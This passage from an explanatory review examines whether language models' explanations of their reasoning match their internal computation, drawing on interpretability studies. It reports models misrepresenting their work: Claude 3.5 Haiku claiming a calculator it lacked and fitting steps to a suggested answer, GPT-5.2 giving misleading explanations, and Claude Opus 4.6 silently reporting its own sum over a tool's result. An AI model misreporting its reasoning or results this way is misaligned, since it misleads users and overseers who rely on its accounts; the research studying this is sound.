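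A model's written steps can also misrepresent how it got a number. The Anthropic team that traced 36+59 also traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning on a few harder problems. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, the attribution graph shows that it did calculate the answer, using the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of 23423, which it can't compute directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. The graph shows no sign of a real calculation, and the model seems to have guessed, although the researchers note that the graph could have missed something.

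The researchers also gave the model a version of the cosine problem in which it had to multiply the cosine by 5, and told it that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine. According to the graph, it worked backward from the suggested answer, since 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. Suppressing the features for this step moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at those instead. In the square-root problem, it found the correct root whatever they suggested.

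The model may well have used the written 0.8 to get 4. A test of whether the answer depends on the written steps could then count this reasoning as faithful, even though the model chose 0.8 to fit the answer. The examples are few, selected and rather artificial, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Comparing explanations with hidden states

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations that models gave after their answers, as Claude did. Many of the questions required two facts. For example, to name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, a model can first identify Ingmar Bergman and then recall that he was Swedish. The researchers took the linking name, such as Bergman, from the model's explanation and looked for it in the model's internal activity as it read the question, using a technique that makes a model put its own hidden states into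 words.

The results for questions that the models answered correctly were:

| Model | Explanation names the correct link | Correct link found in hidden states | Link named in explanation found in hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.0% | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 74.0% | 58.5% | 60.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 77.8% | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 52.9% | 51.1% |

All four models named the correct link more often than the researchers could find it in the models' activity. Sometimes a model may have connected *Persona* with Sweden directly and mentioned Bergman only when it had to explain its answer. That would resemble Claude's reply, which described a valid method that Claude had probably not used. But the technique may also have missed names that were present, and finding a name doesn't prove that the model used it. The models answered no more than 22.3% of the questions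 correctly, so the table covers a minority of cases.

A second experiment, in which models sorted news articles and legal documents, provides causal evidence. When a model's explanation cited a concept such as business, the researchers removed that concept from the model's hidden states and measured the effect on the probability of its answer. For correct answers, between 53% and 96% of the cited concepts mattered, depending on the model and the type of document. Larger models did not consistently score higher.

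Bhan and colleagues also shifted the models' activity in a direction associated with faithful explanations, which corrected about 8% to 11% of the unfaithful explanations on the two-fact questions.

These tests look inside the model to check whether it used a particular fact or topic, and facts and topics have ordinary names. To report its "sum ~92" features, however, a model would have to describe something for which its training text probably has no standard phrase.

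### Predicting decisions from explanations

An explanation can also be useful if it helps someone predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar questions. Most of the questions came from real data. For instance, a model might judge from a short description whether a patient has heart disease, and then judge a patient who differed in one or two respects.

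Five other models predicted the answer to the second question. They always saw the first question and its answer, and made one prediction with the explanation and one without it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

*normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)*

If accuracy rose from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain would be 30%, because 6 of the 20 percentage points separating the model from perfect accuracy would be gone. The actual gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so every model's explanations helped on average. They helped most on questions about diabetes (42.8%) and least on moral dilemmas (6.0%).

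A plausible explanation might help even if it has nothing to do with how the model decided. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the Claude 4.5 family, the gain was 30.2% with the model's own explanations and 28.0% with those of other models. The difference is some evidence of self-knowledge, but most of the gain didn't require it.

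Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) supports the main finding and shows that explanations help both people and models make such predictions, though the size of the benefit depends on how researchers construct the second question. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) suggests caution. It shows that a predictor can score above 0.7 on several datasets without seeing the other model's explanations or answers, because the predictor can often guess the right label by itself. Mayne and colleagues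 partly avoid this problem by subtracting the accuracy predictors reach without an explanation.

This method can test reports about which considerations influenced a decision, but it would be useless for simple addition. Claude 3.5 Haiku got all 10,000 sums right, so a competent predictor would foresee its answers with 100% accuracy without the explanation, and the formula would divide by zero. Carrying and the two pathways give the same sums, so testing Claude's explanation requires examining the model's internal computation.

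### Training models to report on their internals

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, came closer to testing reports of a mechanism. They ran experiments on a model, then trained a copy of it to state the results. In one task, the researchers gave the original model a sentence to complete, such as "Paris is the capital of", and replaced some of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". The copy had to say whether the answer would change and, if so, to what. In another task, it had to say how removing a hint would affect the answer to a multiple-choice question.

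The researchers also trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to describe the same experiments on Qwen3-8B. The table shows how often each model's description was exactly right:

| Experiment on Qwen3-8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B | Trained Llama-3.1-8B | Trained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing internal activity | 5.0% | 54.1% | 64.0% |
| Removing a hint | 8.9% | 58.1% | 83.4% |

Without training, Qwen did very poorly on both tasks. It rarely predicted that removing a hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that this happened about half the time. This supports the view that a model can learn to do something without learning to describe how it does it. But Qwen improved after training, so the failure need not be permanent.

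Llama's scores show that a model can learn much of this about another model. Qwen's advantage suggests that access to its own internal representations also helps. In a third task, models described in words what activates a given feature of Llama-3.1-8B. Trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B did better than a trained Qwen3-8B, and at least as well as the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is self-explanation only in a loose sense, because training changes the copy while the original stays fixed. Their tasks involved facts, hints and features, not arithmetic. The same approach could be tried on addition by training a model to predict, for example, that suppressing "_6" in 36+59 changes the answer to 98. Success would show that the model can learn to predict the results of such experiments, but not that it would mention its pathways when asked how it added.

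### Detecting an inserted concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested whether a model notices when a known concept is put into its activity. Researchers at Anthropic obtained the pattern for a word by recording the model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about" that word, then subtracting its average activity for other words. They added this pattern to the residual stream while the model answered a question about whether it detected an injected thought.

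Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials, under the best conditions the researchers found. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the word for the concept, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own text. The released version of Claude 3.5 Haiku did not stand out, but a version trained to avoid refusals correctly named injected concepts significantly more often than it falsely reported an injection.

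Detecting that something is unusual seems easier than identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models, which could detect an injection even when they couldn't reliably identify it. The models tended to name common, concrete things instead. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that detection is strongest when a model responds as a trained assistant. They attribute the ability mainly to assistant training rather than to the earlier learning from text.

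An inserted concept is much simpler to report than a method. It corresponds to one word and is present while the model answers, whereas a description of addition has to cover several earlier steps.

Another of Anthropic's experiments tested whether a model would say it had intended an earlier answer. The researchers asked the model for the word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say the word, the model usually said it was an accident. It was more likely to say the word was intentional if the researchers had also injected the concept of "bread" into its internal activity before the forced answer. Injecting the concept afterward, during the question about intent, had no similar effect.

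So a model's statement about an earlier answer can depend on what was happening inside it before that answer. This counts against the broad claim that models explain themselves only by rereading the conversation. But when the model accepted "bread" as intentional, it also invented a reason why the word had come to mind, and this is the kind of reason people ask for with a question such as "how did you get that?"

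Anthropic's later work on what a model can report suggests why it might be unable to report most of its activity. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place the reportable part in a band of intermediate layers. Anthropic compares the rest to the automatic processes by which the brain adjusts posture or breathing. If the steps of addition belong to this automatic part, Claude could use them without being able to describe them. That would fit its reply about carrying, but a test on addition would be needed to establish that these steps are automatic.

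### An arithmetic answer that did not come from the tool

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report a more recent case, involving arithmetic in a newer model, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained two copies of a model together. One turns the model's activity at a token into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that text alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information about the activity the text must contain.

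The researchers used this tool on Claude Opus 4.6 after noticing that it sometimes ignored the results of other software. In one test, a user asked it to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

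The texts suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it used the tool and later returned to it. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while Claude read the problem, and its own answer influenced its reply more than the tool's answer did. The features for numbers ending in 91 resemble the "sum = _95" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the newer model also seems to represent the last two digits of an answer.

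Claude's reply was misleading about where 491 came from. Some of the texts mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the discrepancy at that point, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

A separately trained copy writes the texts with direct access to the activity, so they are not self-reports like Claude's explanation of 36+59. They often contain false details about what the model has read, so the researchers place more trust in general themes and in claims that recur over several tokens. For the same reason, they checked the account of 491 against the attribution graph.

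The comparison also concerns the source of a number rather than the method that produced it. In none of these experiments did researchers ask a newer model how it added two numbers and compare its reply with a trace of the addition. The tools to do this exist even for the original model, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained a pair of copies for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers could apply that pair to the tokens where Claude writes "carried the 1" and look for any sign of the earlier estimate of the sum.
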